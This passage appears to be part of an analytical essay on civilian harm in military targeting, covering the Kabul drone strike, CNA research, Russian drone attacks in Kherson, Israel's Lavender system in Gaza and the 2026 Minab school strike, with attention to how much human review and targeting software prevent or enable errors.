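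A challenger who sees the same video and threat reports as everyone else may come to agree with them, as several sailors on the Vincennes did. The job would be more useful if it included looking for evidence that the suspect was innocent. In this case, the most useful step would have been to find out who used the building where Ahmadi had stopped twice. It was used by an aid organisation registered with the US government's development agency. If the challenger had learned this and had the authority to delay the strike, all ten people might have lived.

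An autonomous weapon would probably not have helped. If it had been instructed to attack a white Corolla that had visited the first compound and picked up heavy containers, it would have attacked Ahmadi's. Fear of another attack on the airport would not have influenced it, but it would have relied on the same mistaken description of a bomber. It would have spared the children only if it had recognised them and been programmed to hold fire when it did.

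The Americans were also slow to acknowledge the mistake. In 2023 the New York Times obtained part of a Central Command investigation. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) describes the material as 66 redacted pages from an unfinished inquiry. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that analysts believed within three hours that three children were dead. Officials said publicly that they had "no indications" of civilian casualties but were assessing the possibility. General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, called the strike "righteous" three days later, and McKenzie admitted the mistake only on 17 September. The delay could reflect confirmation bias, a wish to protect the military's reputation, or both.

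### How Larry Lewis counted misidentifications

Larry Lewis, a researcher at the American organisation CNA, has studied such mistakes for many years. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on CNA's examination of about 2,000 incidents in countries including Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. CNA found that in about half of the incidents in Afghanistan, the attackers had mistaken civilians for the target. The armed forces had assumed that civilians were usually harmed because they were close to a real target.

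The analysts reconstructed incidents from military records and, where they could, from press reports and information gathered by civil society groups. They compared what the attackers believed with who was actually there. They counted an incident as a misidentification if the attackers had fired at civilians they took for fighters, and as collateral damage if the attackers had fired at a real target and also hit civilians. A misidentification could happen because a civilian looked or behaved like a fighter, or because a crew following a fighter began to follow a civilian without noticing.

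The figure of one half applies only to Afghanistan, and to incidents rather than deaths. If each misidentification killed two people and each other incident killed eight, misidentification would cause half of the incidents but a fifth of the deaths. The analysts could count only recorded incidents, and because they were studying accidents, they left out deliberate attacks on civilians.

CNA also calculated the share of strikes that harmed civilians, which is close to the error rate missing from most of the debate about autonomous weapons. In January 2011 CNA noticed that this share was rising for several kinds of operation in Afghanistan. It alerted the headquarters of the international force, which changed its procedures, and the share fell again. An earlier set of changes had been followed by a 20 percent reduction in civilian harm within a year. CNA had helped to design these changes,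 so it was judging its own advice, and the fighting may have changed too. Still, the results suggest that people can make fewer mistakes when someone counts their mistakes and reports back.

At checkpoints, soldiers shone green lasers at approaching drivers to warn them, but some drivers thought green meant they could go, and the soldiers shot at them. Commanders in Afghanistan banned warning shots after a few had hurt civilians. CNA found that the ban increased harm overall, because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn a driver before shooting at the car.

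Taking more time also helped. A helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road and thought they might be burying a bomb. The crew did not have to attack at once, so it flew round to look from another angle and saw that the two were children. The second look helped because it gave the crew new information, whereas hours of additional video in Kabul gave the team more images that it could interpret in the same way as before.

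### Software that can only warn or veto

Lewis and Ilachinski want software to look for civilians whom people tend to miss. Drone operators often zoom in on the target just before an attack, so they may not see someone walking towards it. A program could watch the wider area and alert the operators. Other programs could detect that a car has parked beside a building since planners last estimated the likely harm, or that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the crew was following. Another could recognise a red cross or red crescent on a roof. The Australian armed forces have already tried this in field experiments.

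In Kabul, an alert might have revealed the children, but it would not have shown that Ahmadi was innocent. If the team had still believed he had a bomb, it might have waited for him to drive away from the compound or decided that the danger to the airport justified firing anyway. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that the Americans treated visits to suspected enemy locations as evidence against someone but had no equivalent process for locations that suggested innocence. Software that marked the aid organisation's office on the map could have corrected the original mistake.

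A warning leaves the decision to the person, while a veto blocks the attack unless someone overrides it. Either way, the software acts only after a person has proposed an attack. If it overlooks a child, the attack goes ahead as it would have without the software. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a child for a fighter starts an attack that nobody had proposed. Software too unreliable to choose targets may therefore still be useful for warning people about them.

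Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven, the American military's main targeting software, identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. Newer versions may be much better. As a rough illustration, suppose these percentages were the chances of noticing a civilian near a target, and that the mistakes of people and software were unrelated.

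| Who is looking | Noticed by people | Noticed by software | Civilians whom both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 84% | None | 16 |
| People who stay alert, with software | 84% | 60% | 6 |
| People who rely on the software | 60% | 60% | 16 |
| People who rely on the software, in bad weather | 60% | 30% | 28 |

The software adds a lot of protection if people keep looking as carefully as before. If they start to treat the lack of an alarm as proof that nobody is there, the benefit can disappear, and in bad weather civilians may be in more danger than without the software. Frequent false alarms could have a similar effect if crews learn to dismiss real ones.

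The software may also report high confidence when it performs poorly. In 2021 an American general described an experimental Air Force targeting program that was right only about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence. Better image recognition also won't reveal civilians who are hidden from every camera, such as those inside a house.

A software veto protects civilians when operators would ignore a warning, but a mistaken veto can also lead to deaths. If Ahmadi's car had contained a bomb, blocking the strike might have led to deaths at the airport. An enemy could also exploit the veto by painting a red cross on an arms store. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest an automatic pause when the software detects signs of danger to civilians. A pause gives people time to check and leaves the final decision to them, but it works only if the strike can wait.

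Armed forces would still have to want such software. Lewis and Ilachinski wrote in 2022 that they saw no armed force choosing equipment for how well it protects civilians. Air Force Times cites a Politico report that in early 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the staff of the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection by about 90 percent. A warning also would not stop an operator who knows that the person on the screen is a civilian and wants to kill him.

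### The hunters of Kherson

Ukrainian forces retook Kherson in November 2022, and the Russians withdrew across the Dnipro River. Russian drone units on the far bank began systematically attacking civilians in July 2024, according to *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the UN Human Rights Council's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine.

Most of the drones were ordinary commercial models that Russian units had modified to drop explosives. The pilot watched the ground through the drone's camera, picked someone and released the explosive. In September 2024 a drone followed a 23-year-old woman on her bicycle and wounded her in the leg. In January 2025 a man hid under a tree, and a drone stopped above him and dropped an explosive that caused five serious injuries. Some pilots waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors, which probably made the explosion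 deadlier. Drones also hit buses and ambulances.

The Commission interviewed 91 people from the area, including victims, witnesses and medical staff. It examined more than 300 videos and worked out where 124 of them had been filmed. Much of the footage came from Russian Telegram channels that appeared to be run by the drone units or people close to them, and only the drones' own cameras could have recorded it. Most attacks happened in daylight, and the Commission found no soldiers or military equipment at the places and times of the incidents it investigated. It concluded that the pilots could see that their targets were civilians.

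Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured by drones in two districts of the province between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. Interfax-Ukraine's *Invaders increasingly use short-range drones against civilians, 127 killed in Kherson alone* (2026) gives their later total of 287 killed and 2,549 injured in the Ukrainian-held parts of the province. The two counts may cover different areas and periods, so subtracting one from the other would not show how many people died in between.

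In May 2025 the Commission found that Russian forces had committed the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians. It also found that they had committed murder as a crime against humanity, because the attacks were widespread, systematic and part of an organised policy. It judged that the attacks' main purpose was to spread terror. In October 2025 the Commission reported that units under a centralised command had used the same method over a wider area, which the UN (2025) put at more than 300 kilometres of riverbank across three provinces. Euromaidan Press (2025) reports that this second investigation drew on interviews with 226 people and on 247 incidents whose locations the Commission had established. The Commission concluded that the attacks also amounted to the crime against humanity of forcible transfer, because they had driven residents from their homes.

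These findings come from a commission of inquiry, not a court. Russia generally denies targeting civilians. It does not recognise the Commission and answered none of its questions about the drones. Russian officials have accused Ukrainian drone crews of attacking civilians in the same province, but the Commission could not confirm this because Russia did not cooperate. Some of the civilian cars in the videos may have been carrying soldiers, but that would not explain attacks on cyclists, people at bus stops and ambulance crews.

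The attacks have continued. Pitsuriak and Kovalenko (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site Babel, report that the Commission's chairman described an increase in civilian casualties from drones near the front and said Russia had ignored 41 appeals from the Commission since 2022. On 26 November 2026 a drone dropped explosives on Komyshany, near Kherson, and killed a 59-year-old man, according to UA.News' *In Komyshany, in the Kherson region, a Russian drone killed a local* (2026).

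### Seeing the victim and refusing the order

Many critics of autonomous weapons say that compassion can stop a soldier from killing. Heller replies that bomber crews never see the people below, but the drone pilots in Kherson could watch a person run and hide, and some used what they saw to choose a deadlier moment. They also had everything that meaningful human control requires: enough information to recognise a civilian, time to follow him and the power to leave him alone. An attack under meaningful human control can therefore be fully the pilot's own decision and still be unlawful.

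Seeing a victim may still have deterred some pilots. The channels posted videos of attacks, so they would not show a pilot who saw a cyclist and flew away, and nobody has published a count of pilots who refused or deliberately missed. The pilots' environment also encouraged killing. The channels called them hunters and set their videos to music, and the Commission knew of no attempt by the Russian authorities to stop them. Pilots might have behaved differently if they had expected to be put on trial.

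The Kabul team tried to limit the harm to bystanders but did not notice the children. Clearer video might have saved the children, but it would only have helped the pilots in Kherson aim.

A machine given the Russian pilots' orders might do more harm than they did. By 30 July 2024 the Telegram channels were describing a "red zone", which one map showed covering about 45 square kilometres. One post read, "Everything that moves will be destroyed." Software could follow that rule just by detecting movement inside a boundary, without being able to tell a soldier from a civilian. It would never refuse, and one crew could launch many drones without guiding each one to its victim.

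The number of lives saved when pilots refuse to attack civilians depends on how easily commanders can replace those pilots. If ten of 100 pilots refuse and their drones stay on the ground, there may be about a tenth fewer attacks, but if other pilots fly those drones, the number of attacks may not change. In Kherson, any refusals were too few to stop a campaign that has lasted more than two years, but they may have saved some people. An autonomous drone, once launched, would have no pilot who could refuse to attack.

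A fixed software ban on attacking civilians would have helped little in Kherson, because an army that attacks civilians as official policy could leave the ban out. The manufacturer could not easily have imposed one either. DJI, the Chinese company that made many of the drones in the videos, had halted its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 and forbidden its dealers to sell drones for combat. Russian units still obtained DJI drones and fitted them with explosives, and they might also have been able to remove a software ban.

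The pilots' videos, posted on Telegram, also helped investigators show that the killings were intentional. An autonomous drone could record video too, but the footage might not reveal whether an attack on a cyclist was intended or a mistake. Investigators would need the drone's instructions, which an army is less likely to publish.

### Drones that finish an attack by themselves

Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, especially near the target. Some drones can therefore steer themselves through the final approach to a target the pilot has already chosen, as earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could. According to Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral source, the Russian V2U picks out its own targets.

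Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that its drones strike only on the operator's command, "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow". Every other Ukrainian drone company the outlet interviewed also said it left the final decision to a person. Matviyuk is also cautious about automatic targeting because, he said, it finds fewer than half of the targets at the front, where most are camouflaged. He thinks it would work better in a large offensive against targets in the open, and his company is working on more autonomy. These are manufacturers' accounts of their own products, and army units may use the drones differently.

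An autonomous final approach could protect civilians or endanger them. A piloted drone that loses its link may crash into a house, while one with autonomous guidance may still hit the military vehicle its pilot chose. But if a child runs up to the vehicle after the link fails, the pilot can no longer turn the drone away, even if the target was identified correctly. Lewis and Ilachinski found that people or vehicles moving into the target area unnoticed were among the leading causes of civilian harm in recent American operations.

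The casualty counts from Kherson cannot show whether automatic guidance for a drone's final dive affects civilian harm, because they do not separate drones with this guidance from drones that a pilot steers all the way. Most of the drones the Commission described dropped explosives from above and flew home, so the guidance probably played little part. A useful study would compare the same model of drone with and without the guidance, under similar jamming, by counting the civilians each version hit for every military target it destroyed.

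## The Lavender system in Gaza

In Gaza, a program called Lavender marked men as suspected militants, and Israeli intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each one before approving the bombing of his home. The American team in Kabul, by comparison, watched one car for eight hours before attacking it. Lavender only rated people, so it was a decision-support system with a person in the loop.

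Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Abraham, an Israeli journalist, interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such software during the war. +972 also shared their accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so Guardian coverage that relies on them is not independent confirmation.

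### From a score to a strike

In earlier wars, the officers said, the only people Israel bombed at home were senior commanders, and only after it had confirmed each man's rank, address and presence. After Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240 on 7 October 2023, the army decided that it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it needed a quick way to find tens of thousands of them.

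Lavender compared surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with data on known members of Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine" without naming Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

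About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers use the lists without examining the reasons for a score or the intelligence behind it. At its peak, the list held about 37,000 people, though its size depended on the threshold score officers set for treating someone as a target. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said his unit lowered the threshold on days when it ran out of targets.

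Once an officer had checked that the person was male, another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked his phone and sent an alert when he entered his family's home. Officers considered how many civilians the strike might kill, and aircraft bombed the house, usually at night. One officer said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

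### What the Israeli military denies

The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) contains the military's full reply. The military said it had no artificial intelligence system that identified terrorists or tried to predict who was one, and described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

| Reported claim | Basis for the claim | The military's answer |
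|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four unnamed officers | The database is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
| The human check took about 20 seconds | B., describing his own work | Analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful |
| About 10 percent of the names were wrong | Unnamed officers, citing an internal check | No figure given |
| Commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Two unnamed officers | Commanders assess the expected harm and advantage for each target |
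| Officers used only unguided bombs against junior militants | Three unnamed officers | Most munitions were guided, and aircraft systems help crews to aim the others |

Some of these statements could be true together, because the military described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. Commanders can let their staff skip an independent examination that the rules demand.

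The denial that Israel uses any system to predict who is a militant is harder to accept. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of artificial intelligence at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. He said his unit ranked the results and set the threshold, and that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes this tool was either Lavender or another built on the same technology. In November 2023 the military acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

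There is less evidence for the officers' account of how people used the scores. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, cautions that outsiders can't fully check the claims without access to the military's systems. The six officers had little obvious reason to invent an account that reflects badly on them, but they may not be typical. UN figures are consistent with the reported attacks on homes. In the first month of the war, more than half of the dead, 6,120 people, came from 1,340 families. But the figures don't show how many of these people died because of a name on Lavender's list.

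### Twenty seconds and ten percent

At 20 seconds per name, checking 37,000 names would take about 206 hours. Twenty officers could do that in about one ten-hour day.

B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He said officers listened for a male or female voice. The military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so a woman's voice indicated an error. The check could not detect a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked. It also missed what B. called the most common mistake, when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. An officer who heard that man's voice would take it as confirmation, and the air force would bomb the wrong family.

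If 10 percent of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list included about 3,700 people who should not have been on it. Nobody has published how many of the listed people Israel attacked, so this figure is not a count of deaths. It also leaves out relatives who were at home with the people listed.

The true number of wrong names could also be quite different. If the sample contained 300 names and 30 were wrong, the margin of error would put the true rate between about 6.6 and 13.4 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on the full list. Changes to the threshold may matter more. Suppose 20,000 people scored above the original threshold and 10 percent of them were wrongly listed. If a lower threshold added 17,000 people and 30 percent of them were wrongly listed, the list would contain 7,100 wrong names, or 19 percent. The checkers may also have counted police officers as correct results because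 they worked for Gaza's Hamas government, even if they were not fighters.

A known error rate can also be used to test the human review. If ten of every 100 names are wrong and reviewers refuse only one, they miss at least nine errors. The Israeli military has not published how often its officers refused a name.

B. said he trusted statistics more than the judgment of a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is close to what Arkin and Heller argue about emotion. He added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Schwarz and Renic fear this effect. Nobody can say whether Lavender chose targets less accurately than human analysts would have, because the analysts' error rate under the same pressure is unknown. But before the war, analysts could investigate only a few dozen people, so they would have wrongly named far fewer people even with a higher error rate.

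### How civilians get onto the list

The tool in the 2023 presentation used positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, developers give the program data on people they have labelled as militants. Everyone else is unlabelled, including civilians and any unidentified militants, so the program has no group of confirmed civilians to learn from. It finds features that are more common among the labelled people and gives high scores to others who share them.

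The scores therefore depend on whom the developers labelled. One officer who had worked with Lavender's developers told Abraham that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. He said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry whom he did not consider militants. A rescue worker may call police officers and ambulance crews at all hours. If the program learns to treat that pattern as a sign of militancy, it will also give high scores to other civilians who make similar calls.

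Officers said Lavender had marked police and civil defence workers, as well as relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. Human Rights Watch sees a further risk in Israel's broad legal definitions, since the military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups. If developers used similar definitions in Gaza, they could have labelled people who had never fought as militants. There is no public evidence on whether they did.

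A clue can also lose its value when war breaks out. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 percent of militants and 2 percent of other people often changed phones before the war, making the habit 15 times as common among militants. After Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza and cut off the electricity, those figures might rise to 60 and 40 percent. The habit would then be only one and a half times as common among militants, but a program trained on the older data would still treat it as strong evidence that someone is a militant.

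A reviewer who sees only a name and a score of 90 cannot detect any of this. He would need to see which features raised the score, how old the data were and how the developers defined a militant. He would also need evidence independent of the score, such as an intercepted order to the man or a report from someone who had seen him with a fighting unit. To avoid the mistake with borrowed phones, he would have to know who was carrying the phone that night.

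Some errors are visible only in the list as a whole. A single civil defence worker with a high score might also be a militant, but 300 of them among a few thousand names would suggest bad training data. Someone would have to sort the names by occupation to notice. Baum and Laux propose that a separate person review the overall pattern of decisions, which would suit this problem well.

### Three causes of harm

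Better data could have reduced Lavender's classification errors, and careful reviewers could have caught some of the rest. But civilians died even when Lavender had correctly identified a militant, because commanders permitted strikes that they expected to kill many people around him.

Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. For some senior commanders it accepted more than 100. B. said that the limit for junior militants started at 15, fell to five and later rose again. He said that when the limit was five, officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was at home.

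The table shows what each remedy might achieve for 100 planned strikes if 10 percent of the targets are wrong. In this calculation, each house holds ten other people, as in an example that one officer gave Abraham, and a strike kills everyone inside.

| Review and limit | Militants killed | Wrongly listed men killed | Other civilians killed | All civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real review, ten others in each house | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
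| Perfect review, ten others in each house | 90 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Perfect review, with ten new strikes on real militants | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| No real review, but strikes only when two others are home | 90 | 10 | 200 | 210 |

A perfect reviewer saves the ten wrongly listed men and the 100 people living with them. He does nothing for the other 900 residents, because the men they live with really are militants. If the army then attacks ten more militants to replace the cancelled strikes, he saves only ten civilians overall. One officer, C., told Abraham that when someone called off an attack, the unit moved on to the next target, with "another 36,000 waiting".

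The stricter limit saves 800 people even though nobody reviews the names. But officers would have to wait longer for a chance to attack, and some militants would survive to fight. The table doesn't include these military disadvantages.

This reviewer only confirms who the target is. A reviewer with the power to refuse a strike because it would kill too many civilians could have saved more people, and the law requires someone to make that judgment. But according to the officers, commanders had decided in advance how many civilian deaths to permit in a strike on any junior militant, whatever his importance. The American armed forces have used similar numbers as thresholds above which a more senior officer must approve the strike. Such a threshold can lead to more scrutiny, whereas the officers in Gaza described a number used in place of scrutiny.

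Abraham also reports that on several occasions a bomb destroyed a house when the target was not inside, because officers had not checked his location in real time. Human Rights Watch points out that mobile phone data often cannot locate a person precisely enough for such an attack. Checking whether the target was home would have spared those families, and would not have required anyone to decide whether he was a militant.

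### Approval that makes an attack look lawful

If the 20-second check caught so few errors, its main effect may have been on how the attacks looked to others. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Each strike had a named target and an officer's approval, so each could be defended separately even if nobody had examined the evidence.

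Ben Daniel's article also describes pressure from Israel's leaders, according to TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a summary by Turkey's state broadcaster that is openly hostile to Israel. Two days into the bombing, the military's chief of staff reportedly told the cabinet that his forces had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. By the 35th day the military said it had hit 15,000, twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. That is nearly 430 a day, about three times the 2014 rate. The total includes buildings, which a different program, the Gospel, helped to select.

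The legal scholar Rosa Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, makes the argument more generally. The law requires attackers to verify their targets, and the public tends to assume that a person who approves an attack has done so. But a system that produces finished target profiles removes much of the context that person would need. Villar concludes that the approval gives the attack an "illusory" legitimacy. She also writes that armed forces adopt such systems to help win public acceptance, which is harder to show. The Israeli officers gave a simpler reason, that commanders wanted more targets than people could find.

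Villar wants to restore human judgment but does not call for a ban on military AI. She does not object to software that gathers information and leaves people to determine who is a lawful target. This would take far more time for a list as long as Lavender's. If each name took two hours, 100 analysts working ten hours a day could review 500 names a day and finish the list in 74 days. A commander who took the review seriously could order only as many attacks as the analysts could check.

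Amy Neustein (2026), in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, defends Lavender as inevitable. According to the summary in Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟*, she argues that Israel was short of time because Hamas held more than 240 hostages and allied governments wanted the fighting to wind down. She adds that human analysts are biased too, and that relying on them alone might have pushed the army towards cruder methods. A slower campaign could have cost lives, including those of hostages, but the officers' accounts give little support to the idea that Lavender made the attacks more precise, since they describe unguided bombs dropped on family homes.

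Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) rejects time pressure as an excuse when an armed force's own choice of method created it. Although Israel did not choose the hostage crisis, it did choose to pursue tens of thousands of junior militants in their homes, and according to B., commanders shouted for more targets when the list ran short.

Some critics think better review would not be enough. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, whose analysis is discussed in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), conclude that Lavender itself violates international humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on any AI system until they introduce safeguards, including limits on speed and scale that keep the work within users' mental capacity. It is unclear whether this moratorium would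 cover the software Lewis and Ilachinski propose, which only warns of civilians near a target.

Investigations after the attacks could show whether officers had properly checked the targets they approved. The military says it thoroughly examines exceptional incidents. By August 2026, however, it had examined only about 150 cases from tens of thousands of attacks, according to TRT Haber's summary. The summary adds that the army recorded as terrorists all the people it killed after Lavender had marked them. If that is right, the army's records would hide Lavender's mistakes, and training a later version on them would teach it to repeat those mistakes. To judge an approval, an investigator would need to know what evidence the officer had opened, how long he had spent on it and how many other names he had refused.

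## The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab during morning lessons. The mistake began with an entry that people had put into an American target database years earlier, whereas in Gaza a program had produced the list of targets. A Tomahawk is not an autonomous weapon, because it flies to a place that people have chosen. Many people handled this target before the launch.

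### The attack and the death toll

According to Amnesty International, air strikes across Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time, and the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were there. Some were children of officers at the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard navy base. Others came from local families, mostly from Iran's Baluch minority, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

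Published death tolls range from just over 150 to 182. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried in the Los Angeles Times, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. According to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026), Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156 in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Of the pupils killed, 73 were boys, although many reports say the strike hit a girls' school.

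Other counts are higher than the prosecutor's. ProPublica, citing Iranian health officials, reports more than 165 dead, and the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) gives at least 175. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed. The higher counts may include people counted twice, but nobody has publicly explained the differences.

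Accounts of the attack itself also conflict. Officials cited by Bloomberg describe two missiles. Just Security describes three strikes, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had moved the children after the first. A teacher quoted in Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* remembers two simultaneous sounds. If there was a pause long enough to move children, someone watching might have had time to call off a later strike, but not if the missiles landed together.

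The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks, and a preliminary US military review found by early March that American forces were probably responsible. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first blamed Iran. The Pentagon began its full investigation in March. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. On 22 November, the Russian site 72news, summarising an article in The Atlantic, noted that officials had still not given the causes of the strike. No final report was public by then.

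Most of what is known about the investigation therefore comes from unnamed officials. They may be right, but some may want to shift the blame to software, budget cuts or another office.

### How the school stayed on the target list

In 2013 the school building and the naval base still formed one compound. Satellite images show that by 2016 a fence separated them, the watchtowers were gone and three public entrances had opened. A sports field had appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were now blue and pink. The school also had an online presence for years.

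The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to the American armed forces, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that ran the attack, reportedly created the target coordinates from this listing without checking it against current images.

At least one analyst had noticed the changes. Officials told Bloomberg that the analyst recorded them in 2019 in a system that wasn't connected to the main target database. CNN's sources said that a separate surveillance tool detected the changes but that the findings never reached the database. The two accounts may describe the same discovery.

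According to a New York Times report cited in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, targeting officials relied on satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. This is puzzling, because commercial images from 2018 already showed a football pitch and play markings. The officials' images may have been older than reported, or too blurred to show these features. People who expected to see a naval base may also have failed to recognise the signs of a school.

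The most serious allegation concerns warnings just before the war. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had alerts showing that intelligence on some targets was years old and needed checking again. Senior officers ignored the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays the CNN report. Centcom did not respond to the outlet's questions. If the sources are right, commanders knew they were relying on old data, though not that this building was a school. Nobody has published how many targets carried such an alert. If most did, the alerts gave officers little reason to single out Minab, but the whole list needed checking again.

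### Who could have caught the mistake

American targeting doctrine divides targeting into six phases, from setting the commander's objectives to assessing the results. Calls for a human in the loop usually bring to mind only one part of this process, a person approving or refusing an attack. In Just Security's assessment, the failure occurred in the second phase, when staff must confirm that a proposed target is lawful and that the information about it is current.

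| Who | What they could have done | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| DIA analysts | Correct the building's entry | The entry still described a military site |
| The analyst who noticed the changes | Get the finding into the target database | Recorded it in an unconnected system |
| Centcom targeting officers | Compare the entry with a recent image or a public map | Used the old data |
| Senior commanders | Order a new check after the alerts | Bypassed the alerts, according to CNN |
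| Civilian-harm staff | Look for schools near the base | Did not review the site |
| Military lawyers | Ask how old the evidence was | No detailed public account |
| The launch crew | Very little without other information | Fired at the coordinates |

More approvals at the bottom of this table would have added little, because reviewers reading the same false description might all have approved the strike too. A lawyer asked whether it is legal to attack a naval building will correctly answer yes, and Just Security points out that a legal review based on the DIA's classification would not have exposed the error.

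A former adviser on civilian harm told ProPublica that whoever fires a Tomahawk is "part of a system". The person firing it cannot inspect a town hundreds of kilometres away and has to trust that others have done so. Meaningful human control over such a strike depends mostly on work done long before the launch.

Spreading the work over so many people also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Just Security argues that a targeting mistake would probably lack the intent that the International Criminal Court's statute requires for a war crime. It considers dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law, a more realistic charge if investigators can tie the failure to a particular person. In September 2026, however, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan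 Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They wrote that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

### The dispute over Maven

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data sources in one program. Staff can use it to find possible targets, rank them and plan how to attack them. It also uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to summarise documents. Maven began as a Pentagon project to apply artificial intelligence to intelligence work, and Jack Shanahan was its founding director.

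Albergotti (2026) argues against blaming the software in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, said that analysts had failed to recognise changes in satellite images or to add public information about the school to the database. They also said that the base was a deliberate target, probably from a list that Centcom had kept for decades, and that the military used artificial intelligence mainly to identify unknown or moving targets. A search of Iranian business listings would have found the school, and Albergotti thinks software would have been less likely than people to miss it.

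The first part of this argument is well supported. The entry was wrong years before Maven became central to American targeting, and nothing public suggests that a program misidentified the school as a barracks. The low accuracy reported for Maven's image recognition therefore does not explain the strike. Marta Bo, the lawyer who had earlier replied to Heller, also considered human error the key factor when she discussed the case for the Asser Institute.

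But Albergotti wrote in March, six months before Bloomberg's officials described how Centcom had used Maven. The officials said that staff had entered the misclassified site into the program with other potential targets, and that the program included it in its recommendations for the first day. Some staff relied on Maven too much, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent information. The officials did not know why staff expected this. Palantir replied that it was "not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

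Both sides can be partly right. A program can process a false entry exactly as designed, with no recognition error, and still make a mistake more likely if automation bias leads its users to believe that it has checked the entry. Just Security raises the possibility that Maven "laundered" the old classification by giving it an appearance of analytical confidence. To confirm this, investigators would need to know what the screen showed about the site and whether anyone took the site's inclusion on the list as proof that someone had verified it.

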